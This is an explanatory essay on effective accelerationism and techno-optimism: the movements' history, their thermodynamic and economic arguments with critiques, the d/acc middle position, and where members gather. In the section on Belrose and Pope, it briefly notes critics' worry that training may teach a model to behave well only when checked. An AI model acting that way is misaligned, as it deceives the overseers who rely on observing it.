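# Belief reinforcement in accelerationist and techno-optimist communities

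## What are effective accelerationism and techno-optimism?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose members want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. It started on Twitter in 2022, partly as a joke, and by the end of 2023 some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had added "e/acc" to their profiles. Techno-optimism is the broader and older view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely restrain it. Most people who hold this view do not call themselves e/acc.

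In debates about AI, "optimist" and "pessimist" describe beliefs about risk rather than temperament. Optimists think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while pessimists consider one a serious possibility. Many pessimists still expect AI to bring great benefits if people survive its arrival.

### From Twitter to the manifesto

An older form of accelerationism developed in the 1990s in the circle around Nick Land, a British philosopher. He described capitalism as a process with its own momentum, heading towards a machine intelligence that would leave humanity behind. The word caught on only after the academic Benjamin Noys used it in a critical 2010 book, and other writers have since applied it to very different programmes, some of them socialist and some violently far-right.

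The "effective" in the name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. Four pseudonymous Twitter users coined the term "effective accelerationism": Beff Jezos (a play on the name of Amazon's founder), bayeslord, swarthy and creatine_cycle. The group formed in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. In a transcript of one such conversation, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalls that he and his friends would discuss the meaning of life there, then "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it.

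The exact dates come from *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. On 31 May 2022, swarthy published a newsletter that defined e/acc and distinguished it from EA and right-wing accelerationism. Around the same day, three of the four founders joked on Twitter about having invented a philosophy "with the boys". On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which gave e/acc a theory based on thermodynamics. Some accounts credit the May newsletter to all four founders, while Know Your Meme credits only swarthy. Swarthy was probably the sole author, since Jezos and bayeslord refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy". It is harder to tell how serious any of the founders were. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Jezos admitted his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a post its writer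 only half means.

Posts about e/acc that year drew a couple of hundred likes at a time. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a previously obscure argument about the dangers of AI became public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, many of them AI technologists. The New Atlantis treats e/acc as a reaction both to technologists publicly fearing their own work and to a decade of hostility toward the tech industry. That wider hostility would explain why so many people who adopted the label had nothing to do with AI.

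Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the movement's most important recruit. He joined its founders in an audio room in March 2023, put "e/acc" in his profile, and in June published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". On 16 October he published a longer essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which declares "We believe in accelerationism". It calls "existential risk" one of the names of a demoralization campaign against technology, and lists @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord and Nick Land as "patron saints" alongside Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace. Fortune (2023) put the manifesto at 5,000 words and complained that Andreessen had spent most of both essays bashing his ideological opponents.

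Six weeks later, on 1 December 2023, Forbes identified the pseudonymous Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, citing a voice comparison by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver. Verdon confirmed it. He was running Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI and had raised $14.1 million. By the end of the month he was giving interviews under his own name, including one on a podcast, quoted in Fortune (2023), in which he defended billionaires and compared their wealth to a kind of vote. The movement was never large and has since become less prominent, but people still use the arguments and insults it popularised.

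### The people e/acc opposes

Accelerationists call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want AI slowed "decels", short for decelerationists. Both names refer mostly to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. The community is much older than e/acc. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to these risks in 2005, and an online forum, LessWrong, later became the community's meeting place. The New Atlantis suggests that rich technologists long supported the community much as a financier supports the arts, without engaging very seriously with its ideas.

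That changed in May 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's staff go much further than most signatories. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected outcome is human extinction.

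People in these debates often cite their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These figures are less precise than they look. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as saying that 10% over the next 20 years is a reasonable number for governments. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, without specifying a period.

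The number matters for policy even if it is loose. In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of EA, Rob Wiblin said that the benefits of speeding AI up easily outweigh a one-in-a-thousand risk, but that carrying on as now is crazy if the risk is one in two. He estimated the risk at about 10%, which he called close to the most inconvenient value possible, because it is unclear which way to go when the risk is between 1% and 10%.

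### Four groups under one name

The term "accelerationist" can cover at least four kinds of people, who have different reasons for their optimism about AI. Several newspapers read Andreessen's manifesto as a statement of e/acc, and from there it is easy to apply the term to everyone who is relaxed about AI.

Self-described e/accs are the easiest group to identify because anyone who adopts the label belongs. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a Turing Church blogger describes looking for reasons not to adopt it and finding none. He saw in e/acc everything that he and others had discussed years before on the mailing lists of the extropians, an earlier group of technological utopians: life extension, mind uploading, and settling space. E/accs' views vary more than their memes suggest. The New Atlantis reports that an informal Twitter poll of e/accs split about evenly between left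 and right, and that bayeslord has insisted the movement has nothing against work on making AI systems reliable.

Techno-optimist investors and founders overlap only partly with e/acc supporters. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and a handful of company founders show sympathy with e/acc. Many others share the enthusiasm for growth but would not put a slogan in their profile. Some belong to calmer related movements such as "progress studies", which the economist Tyler Cowen and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison launched in 2019 to study how societies advance. Investors and founders differ from other supporters in that many own shares in the companies whose regulation is under discussion.

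Open-source developers, who publish their code so that anyone can use and change it, were arguing against restrictions on software more than two decades before e/acc. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as The New Atlantis recounts, they held that nobody should restrict what users did with free code or make programmers liable for it, and technologists fought American export laws that classed encryption software as a munition. Open-source developers now apply the same principle to open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can defend releasing these models on that principle without having an opinion about superintelligence.

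Other researchers are optimistic on technical grounds, because they think the argument for catastrophe contains a mistake. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and has long argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. Scholars from other fields make related arguments. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker spent the autumn of 2026 in a public exchange about AI doom with Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discusses intelligence, consciousness and rationality, and separates AI safety, a practical field, from AI doom. This position is clearly distinct from e/acc, though the tone of such exchanges is sometimes no better. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable.

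One person can belong to several groups. Verdon is a self-described e/acc, a founder with investors to satisfy, and a trained physicist. But evidence about one group does not apply to the others. For example, evidence that venture capitalists believe what suits their portfolios would not show how volunteers who maintain free software form their beliefs.

### A middle position: d/acc

A month after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, published a reply that many readers took as a way out of the quarrel. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) begins with three versions of a popular cartoon of a traveller on a road. In the anti-technology version, safety lies behind the traveller and a dark castle lies ahead. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing the traveller towards a bright castle, so running is the only sensible choice. Buterin's own version keeps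 the bear but splits the road into two branches, one leading to each castle, so the traveller will die by either standing still or taking the wrong branch.

Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay does great harm. But he doesn't think the market will find the right direction by itself, and he treats AI as a special case because it might replace humanity. He proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as protection against pandemics, secure software and tools for checking information. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, noted in its newsletter that he preferred this to giving governments control of AI.

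Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited Buterin with joining ideas that people often think are in tension. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Buterin that his essay might be the only text that both Andreessen and a prominent anti-doom meme account had ever shared with approval. He also raised the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it did not choose a side. Buterin answered that there is more to decide than how fast to go, and that people who want to build can still choose what to build. He conceded that defensive technology takes time, so the programme makes most sense if superintelligence is decades off and much less if it is five years away.

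That weakness looks more serious now that many people in the field expect superintelligence within about three years. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) still joins neither camp. He objects equally to an openly nationalist race for powerful AI and to a plan, which Alexander defends, for conscientious laboratories to build dangerous AI before anyone else and use the lead to make it safe. He argues that these are the same plan in practice, because in both a small group decides that it is the good side and accelerates. Besides extinction, d/acc is mainly concerned with who ends up in control, so it is not a halfway point between fast and slow.

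### Shared beliefs and where they come from

In their 2024 conversation, Wiblin and Buterin guessed that beneath the technical arguments, the camps are divided by how much people trust authority. Wiblin traced his own trust to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, with kind parents, a good school and a fairly benevolent government. Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia". If they are right, each man's views on controlling AI come partly from how much he trusts authority rather than from arguments about AI.

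Suppose nearly all the members of a cycling club think that the city needs more bike lanes, that helmet laws do more harm than good, and that electric bikes are cheating. None of these opinions implies the others, but the members tend to hold them together, which makes them a **belief package**. It can arise through **sorting**, where people who already held these opinions joined because they liked the company, or the club chose them. It can also arise through **conformity**. A newcomer with no view on electric bikes hears jokes about them every Sunday and after six months is making them too, either because she has come to agree or because she has learned what to say. Or the members may agree about bike lanes because they all ride through the same dangerous junction and have seen the same near misses. A single survey of the members could not distinguish between these explanations.

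Knowing how people came to hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. Whether a single authority in charge of AI would abuse its power depends on the authority and the AI, not on Wiblin's schooldays. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy, and it is easy to commit in the AI debate. Andreessen attributes his opponents' fears to *ressentiment*, a mixture of bitterness and rage. A pessimist could just as easily say that investors believe whatever raises the value of their holdings. Either explanation could be accurate even if the belief it explains is true.

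A social explanation can change how much other people should learn from the agreement. Agreement is evidence for a claim to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. If a group would have converged in either case, its agreement gives an outsider no reason to change their view. Agreement among a hundred engineers who each studied the problem separately is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among a hundred who took their view from one admired colleague, who together are closer to a single witness. The same discount applies to a room of founders who all think the danger is imaginary and to MIRI's research staff, who all expect a catastrophe, though both groups' arguments still need an answer.

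## What do accelerationists and techno-optimists believe, and do the beliefs imply one another?

Accelerationists and techno-optimists mostly want the same AI policies: few rules, freely available models and plenty of competition. In their two best-known statements, the founders of e/acc argue for these policies from physics, and Andreessen argues for them from economic history.

### The argument from thermodynamics

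In their July 2022 notes, Jezos and bayeslord build on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter organises itself when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy. England calls one such process dissipative adaptation. Energy dissipates when it turns from a form that can do work, such as sunlight, into waste heat, which increases entropy. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and converts it to entropy.

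They then extend the idea from molecules to life, intelligence and markets. In their view, life replicates because more organisms use more energy. Intelligence does the same work as evolution but faster, by finding patterns that help an organism get resources. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. Such a system adapts best when it contains a lot of variety, which central control reduces. They conclude that people should leave the system free to adapt and help it speed up.

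The physics at the start is real. England begins from a 1999 result by Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance that a process runs forwards with the chance that it runs backwards:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards. If a burst of energy pushes some molecules over a barrier into a new arrangement and then escapes as heat, it can't push them back. Changes that dissipate a lot of energy therefore tend to last. England and his colleagues argue in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the paper that the e/acc founders cite, that this can make a system more likely to reach organised states.

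*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long critique on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but points out that dissipation is only one of four terms that decide which of two outcomes is likelier, so more dissipation doesn't always make an outcome likelier. The other terms are how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system can move to it and back, and how consistent the dissipation is across different routes. Nobody can calculate these for something as complicated as a planet. Mercury dissipates roughly as much sunlight as Earth but is lifeless. A commenter on the essay quotes England's own warning, from 2015, that the likeliest outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards".

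Physicists still disagree about how much dissipation explains. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) defends a strong version, in which selection favours the history that dissipates the most energy overall, even if it dissipates less in some periods. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". Much of the doubt concerns kinetics, meaning how fast a system can move between states. In the simple chemical networks of *Dissipation-driven selection in non-equilibrium chemical networks* (2019), the states on the fastest reaction pathways end up the most populated. In *Entropy and Frenesy*, Maes (2026) argues that entropy production gives a process its direction, while "frenesy", a measure of activity regardless of direction, selects which structures appear. More dissipation is also not always better for life.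 *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) cites models of molecular motors, which move things around in cells and become less efficient when driven harder.

The step from Earth to the universe is weaker still. England's result applies to a system that receives usable energy from outside. Earth gets this energy from the sun, but as far as anyone knows, the universe gets none from outside. Black holes also contain vastly more entropy than anything living. The LessWrong author imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and diverts a small black hole to stop it merging with another near an inhabited system. Doing so would prevent more entropy than the civilisation produces in 3 trillion years. Jezos and bayeslord could reply that they also value intelligence and utility, which their notes do mention, but then their preference for intelligence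 is their own and doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

Thermodynamics doesn't determine how quickly any of this happens. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature, for example, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. A government can't use a tendency that worked over billions of years to decide whether to allow a new AI model this year or in 2040.

### Variety and central control

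Jezos and bayeslord base their case for variety on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. For example, if every firm in an economy grows by 5% a year, average growth stays at 5%. If half the firms grow by 10% and the other half don't grow at all, average growth climbs towards 10% as the fast growers make up more of the economy.

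Fitness in this sense only means growing faster than others. A firm can do that by selling something useful or by dumping its waste in a river. Adaptation also relies on failures staying small. When a restaurant poisons its customers, it closes and other restaurants learn from it. If a single failed experiment killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Fisher's theorem can't settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about whether AI could fail this way.

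Their case against central control is better. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everything below. Andreessen makes a similar point in his manifesto by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the people closest to a market know things no planner can. These are good reasons to doubt that a committee could plan the AI industry, but weaker reasons to oppose a narrow rule, such as a requirement to test whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons. A government can enforce that rule without understanding the whole economy. And if the system is too chaotic for anyone to steer, nobody can know that it will turn out well by itself.

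### From what physics favours to what people should want

Even if the universe did tend towards energy-hungry civilisations, people would still need a reason to want them. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", but the LessWrong author notes that infant death was natural too, and people fought it. If people have a real choice about whether to follow the tendency, it can't be as strong as a physical law like gravity.

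Some accelerationists reply that cultures compete too, so the values that survive will be the ones that favour growth. That may be a good prediction, but people can expect a value to survive and still think it is a bad one. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which defends an ethics based on thermodynamics, argues more boldly that everyone derives values from facts somehow, so the issue is how to do it well. But the book concedes that people in the middle of a crisis find it hard to tell whether they are heading for destruction or for something better, which anyone deciding how fast to build AI would need to know.

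*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) restates the argument for the current boom. It calls growth a physical imperative, answers "an unequivocal no" to the question of whether to halt it, and warns that systems that stop adapting disappear. The warning is the most persuasive part because it doesn't depend on the universe having a will. A country that stops developing AI might well lose out to one that continues, but countries can agree to stop together.

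A reader could also accept every step of the argument, from England's work to capitalism, and still expect AI to replace humanity. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move into machines. They dismiss the worry that those machines might be unconscious "zombies" by claiming, without evidence, that zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. The LessWrong author replies that nothing guarantees the best replicator will be humanity rather than a mindless machine that makes paperclips.

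### Andreessen's case for AI

Andreessen's vision is much friendlier to humans than that of the e/acc founders. He writes that the machinery of technology and markets "works for us", and he hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, that intelligence drives technology, and that AI adds intelligence. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, which leaves 98% for everyone else. He also says that slowing AI down would lead to deaths it could have prevented, such as those from disease and car crashes, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

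Whether a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents depends on how much it reduces the danger from AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths. If the same delay cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million, and Andreessen would be right to oppose it. Nordhaus's figure doesn't help settle this, because it measures how people shared the gains from past inventions.

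Andreessen addresses the danger from AI in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he argues that AI is maths and code that people own and control. He says it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. This misses what most pessimists fear. A chess program isn't alive and wants nothing, but it still beats people who are trying to stop it from winning. Pessimists worry that training could produce a far more capable system that pursues the wrong goal just as effectively. It is harder to answer his other challenge, which is to say what observation would prove the pessimists wrong and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. Optimists who are sure that AI is safe should have to answer the same questions.

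The essay also covers more ordinary risks. Andreessen argues that automation lowers prices, so people have money left to spend on other things, which creates new work. He expects an unprecedented boom if machines do all existing work, and Fortune (2023) reports his estimate that American growth could reach 100% a year. In the manifesto he adds the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. This suggests people would still have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to live on. In the essay he accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, and he would respond with existing laws and defensive uses of AI. He writes that the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not.

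### Six separate claims

The optimistic belief package usually contains six claims:

1. AI will advance fast.
2. A catastrophe is unlikely.
3. The benefits will be very large.
4. Regulation does more harm than good.
5. Releasing models openly is safe.
6. Competition keeps AI in check.

None of these beliefs strictly implies another, but some support each other. Fast progress would bring large benefits sooner. If a catastrophe is unlikely, regulation has less harm to prevent, so its drawbacks matter more. Open release gives small firms and universities models they couldn't afford to train, which increases competition. And if competition restrains AI companies, governments have less reason to step in.

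Other pairs of beliefs are largely independent. Large benefits don't make a catastrophe unlikely. In *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor at the venture capital firm Point Nine agrees "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits but disputes what follows from it. Someone could also think AI extremely dangerous and still oppose regulation, for fear that a government with control over AI would abuse that power. Conversely, someone could think a catastrophe unlikely and still support regulation, just as nobody expects cars to end humanity but governments require them to have brakes.

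Several of the claims are in tension. Fast progress gives developers less time to find faults in one model before they build the next. It also makes open release harder to judge, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people may later combine it with tools that didn't exist when its developers tested it. Competition can keep AI in check only if the competitors stay roughly level, but a company whose AI speeds up its own research might leave the others behind. Competition also gives each company a reason to skip safety tests that its rivals are skipping.

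The clearest conflict is within Andreessen's own programme. He wants open-source AI to spread freely and the West to win a race against China, but Chinese companies can download open models like everyone else. He could answer that openness helps Western researchers more than Chinese ones, which may be true but needs evidence. It is also hard to see how competition would restrain the West once it had won.

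The distrust of authority that Wiblin and Buterin discussed could lead people to hold some of these beliefs together without group pressure. Someone who distrusts authority will probably oppose regulation, favour open release and put more faith in competition, so agreement among accelerationists on all three is only weak evidence of conformity. It would be more suspicious if the people who expected the largest benefits also reliably saw the smallest risks, because the abilities that would make AI so useful could also make it dangerous.

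### Two incompatible kinds of optimism

People can be optimistic about AI because they think it will transform the world for the better, or because they think it is an ordinary tool that people will adopt gradually and keep under control. These are different forecasts. An ordinary tool probably won't make the economy double every year, and if AI is powerful enough to do that, the fact that people control ordinary tools is no reason to expect that they will control AI.

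Andreessen describes AI as both ordinary and transformative. In the 2023 essay he calls it "a computer program like any other", but also says it is quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created and will probably be the "control layer for everything in the world". In the manifesto he predicts an "intelligence takeoff", yet also says that change only happens on the margin. He expects AI's benefits to be transformative but its risks to be as small as a household appliance's. Someone could hold both expectations consistently, but they would have to show that people can control very powerful AI, not just that it is made of code.

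People can also doubt AI's power without being optimists. In *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White objects that EA and e/acc both assume superpowerful AI will arrive soon. She argues that this assumption distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased algorithms and hidden, exploited labour.

### Low risk without the rest of the package

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-developed case for AI as an ordinary tool in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign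 their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Because their claim is about adoption, it isn't refuted by how quickly AI models have improved since they wrote.

They think a takeover by rogue AI is unlikely and oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies. This puts them close to the accelerationists on open release. But they reject the idea of a sudden transformation and worry about inequality, discrimination and the concentration of power. They also want governments to make society more resilient to AI failures and to collect better evidence about those failures, which involves some regulation.

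The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%, and their argument doesn't depend on slow progress. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they point out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, run it as often as they like, and adjust it directly towards the behaviour they want. Parents can't do any of this to a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Critics can answer that developers can read billions of numbers without understanding them, and that training may teach a model to look well behaved only when someone is checking.

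Even if Belrose and Pope are right, their estimate doesn't settle how fast AI development should go. Wiblin thought the right speed was unclear even at a risk of 1%. Easy control also doesn't prevent misuse, since an AI that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a criminal or dictator wants. Someone convinced by Belrose and Pope has less reason to fear rogue AI, but just as much reason to care about who can download a powerful model and who controls the strongest ones.

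## How many accelerationists are there, and where do they meet?

Nobody has counted the accelerationists. At the movement's height, its events drew from a few dozen to a few hundred people. The size of the group matters less than how much contact its members have, because people can only conform to a group they know about. Sixty people who share a group chat might put more pressure on one another than a million who each privately think AI is safe.

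### Does e/acc exist?

In June 2026 Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued that e/acc "barely exists". While discussing whom a planned documentary should interview, she noticed that film-makers treat e/acc as the natural opposition to the AI safety community. Yet she could think of very few notable members besides Verdon, and the three or so e/accs she had spoken to each had unusual views of their own. In public they mostly made points that nearly everyone in AI safety accepts, such as that AI could cure diseases, which couldn't explain the disagreement. Some seemed to hope that AI would replace humanity, while others expected it to be too unimpressive to do any harm. Grace acknowledged that the AI safety community might be just as odd a mixture.

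Grace thinks e/acc survives because it is useful to other people. Its opponents can't forget it because it makes such a good villain, and trolls adopt it for the same reason. Journalists want someone to quote against the AI safety community, and she suspects the real opposition would be dull to interview because it is more like an OpenAI employee who has heard a bit about AI risk but never got round to thinking about it.

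Many people replied, most of them writing as outsiders. Some agreed with Grace. One called e/acc a brief meme that had died, and said that London's large e/acc meetups had ended, though smaller ones continued under other names. Someone inspired by Jezos disagreed, and said they knew many e/accs on Twitter who don't always use the label. Others thought Grace was looking for the wrong thing. They argued that anyone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely has an obvious reason to want AI soon, and that such people don't spend their evenings on forums explaining why AI is good.

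Several replies described different camps. According to one, the smallest consists of followers of Nick Land who think humans deserve to be replaced. Jezos's circle is larger. Its members see the campaign to pause AI as a repeat of the campaign against nuclear power, and they call for acceleration at all costs mainly because that makes a better meme than what they really believe. The largest camp, in this account, wants open-source AI and might accept rules for some future dangerous system, but regards current proposals as a power grab. Another commenter put Andreessen, Tan and probably most of Silicon Valley among people who simply expect better medicine and faster growth. A third had met radical leftists who want AI to arrive quickly, before today's powerful people can use it to entrench themselves.

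These are impressions, and they depend on whom each commenter happened to meet. But Grace and her critics disagree more about whom to call "e/acc" than about the facts. Few people believe the founders' theory about the will of the universe, while many think the risk from AI is small. One commenter objected to calling everyone in the larger group e/acc, since Yann LeCun, for example, is relaxed about AI but doesn't seem to expect the singularity the founders want to hasten.

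If Grace is right that e/accs disagree about almost everything, the movement can't be putting much pressure on its members to accept a doctrine. Any conformity is more likely to concern their shared opposition to slowing AI down.

### Spaces, parties and clubs

A group of friends started e/acc on Twitter. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos credits the name to one of them, called Zesty, who had drifted away from the site by March 2023. In *The Automation Race*, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose recalls first hearing of e/acc around the end of 2022. It seemed to him to consist mainly of bored tech workers who met online late at night to talk about philosophy and complain that people were calling AI a threat.

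The e/acc label spread through Twitter profiles during 2023. In December, Michelle Santiago Cortés reported in *E/acc rising* that Jezos had 67,100 followers and that e/acc had at least seven sub-labels. Some of the profiles belonged to well-connected people in Silicon Valley, but many more belonged to ordinary users, who perhaps hoped to be grouped with people like Andreessen and Tan. Anyone can add a word to a profile, so even an exact count of these profiles would be weak evidence of how many people took part in anything.

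The best-known gathering took place on 6 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference. Hundreds of people attended a party called "Keep AI Open" at 1015 Folsom, a San Francisco nightclub, where a banner read "Accelerate or Die". Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party. The musician Grimes played a DJ set but, according to MusicTech's *Grimes performs at event calling for looser AI rules*, first told the crowd that she disagreed with the party's sentiment and that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI. Some of those attending may also have disagreed with the party's sentiment.

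It is just as hard to judge what people believed at Effective Accelerationism's *E/acc Hackathon*, a weekend event in London that began on 27 January 2024. The organisers called it their biggest hackathon, and 214 people went, according to the event page. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz was one of the judges. The advertised $200,000 in prizes was mostly credit for Amazon's cloud computing service. The only requirement was to "build something cool", so an engineer could enter for the credit without having any opinion on the movement's ideas.

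A smaller event probably involved more conversation. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Io Dodds of The Independent reported in February 2024 that Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, had recently organised an e/acc gathering for about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors. Dodds also interviewed Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who had looked for allies in e/acc and found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Collins was wrong about the meetings, but e/acc had held parties without building institutions. EA has paid staff, grants and career advice, so someone who loses faith in it may also lose a job, whereas people could leave e/acc just by editing their profiles. If optimists do feel pressure to conform, it probably comes more from employers, investors and friends than from the movement itself.

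London's techno-optimists acquired a building, Future House. The Spectator Australia's *‘Nationalise Google!’* (2024) describes a crowded Wednesday night at the members' club, in an old coaching house in Hackney, with a bathtub for bottled beer and a neon sign telling visitors to build something. Future House described itself on the page for its *Meet The Members* event as an event space, workshop, campaigning organisation and social club.

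The club's origins are a small example of sorting. Its founder, Joe Reeve, had been a fellow at Newspeak House, an east London club for people interested in technology and politics, and found it too left-wing. He complained of coming down from his bedroom to find an Extinction Rebellion meeting next to the kitchen. He says three of Future House's founding members were frustrated faculty from Newspeak House. They left because they already disagreed, so the new club can't have made them optimists.

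The separation was only partial, though. Newspeak House hosted events for effective altruists, effective accelerationists and techno-optimists, and a former Oxford PhD student told The Spectator Australia that the same people went to both clubs. People who regularly hear the other side's arguments are harder to describe as an echo chamber.

People can sort themselves by belief more easily online. According to the Latin Times, the Reddit forum r/accelerate began as an alternative for people who found r/singularity and r/futurology too sceptical about AI. Its moderators also exclude some enthusiasts. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that in mid-2025 the moderators said they had banned more than 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator blamed chatbots for feeding unstable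 people's egos.

### Why the label faded

By 2025 there were fewer events under the e/acc name. A San Francisco group called e/acc promised monthly meetups with guest speakers, but in May 2025 its page listed no upcoming events. A Spanish group, also called e/acc, used the same description, so the number of such pages is a poor guide to the number of active communities. In London, Reeve had moved on to politics. He co-founded Looking For Growth, a cross-party campaign to revive the British economy, and The Blindspot found dozens of young tech workers at the campaign's meeting that June. The people and the mood were similar to Future House's, but the campaign targeted the British government.

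An essay published in April 2026 declared e/acc mostly dead. Its author put the peak in the summer of 2024, when bootstrapped founders, famous investors and far-right posters chasing Twitter's payments to popular accounts all repeated the same ideas. By 2026 hardly anyone mentioned the movement on Twitter or on popular technology podcasts. The author thinks it faded because believing in AI no longer set people apart once everyone agreed that AI mattered, and compares e/accs to the hackers of the early internet, whose skills lost their glamour once the internet became ordinary.

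This explains why the label lost its prestige, but it doesn't explain everything. Pessimists also think AI matters enormously, and their community didn't dissolve when the public came to agree. People can also agree that AI matters without agreeing that it should be developed faster. The essay itself describes students dreading the job market and founders watching AI erase their companies' advantages, which are reasons to lose enthusiasm for AI as well as for the label.

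Other explanations fit at least as well. One person who replied to the essay thought e/acc had faded because it won. It had wanted a technology industry free to build without regulation, and in America it largely got one. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a similar mood at a San Francisco party for Nick Land, where the podcaster Justin Murphy announced that "the siege mentality is over!", though that crowd was closer to the far right than most e/accs are. If e/acc faded because it won, the label should become popular again when governments threaten to regulate AI. One of Grace's commenters had a simpler theory, that e/acc gave its members nothing to do apart from posting.

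Noys (2025) writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that very few of the older accelerationists, who hoped technology would carry society beyond capitalism, seem to be left. His remark is not evidence about the number of e/accs, because they want more capitalism.

Verdon is as prominent as ever. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Verdon and Buterin that its crypto podcast had billed as e/acc against d/acc. In July he gave the physicist Stephen Hsu a long interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, recorded for the documentary *Machine God*. He also appears in Longview's *The Accelerationists*, a podcast episode that presents accelerationists as "a rising movement". Grace thought he might have had the most screen time of any optimist in another documentary, *The AI Doc*.

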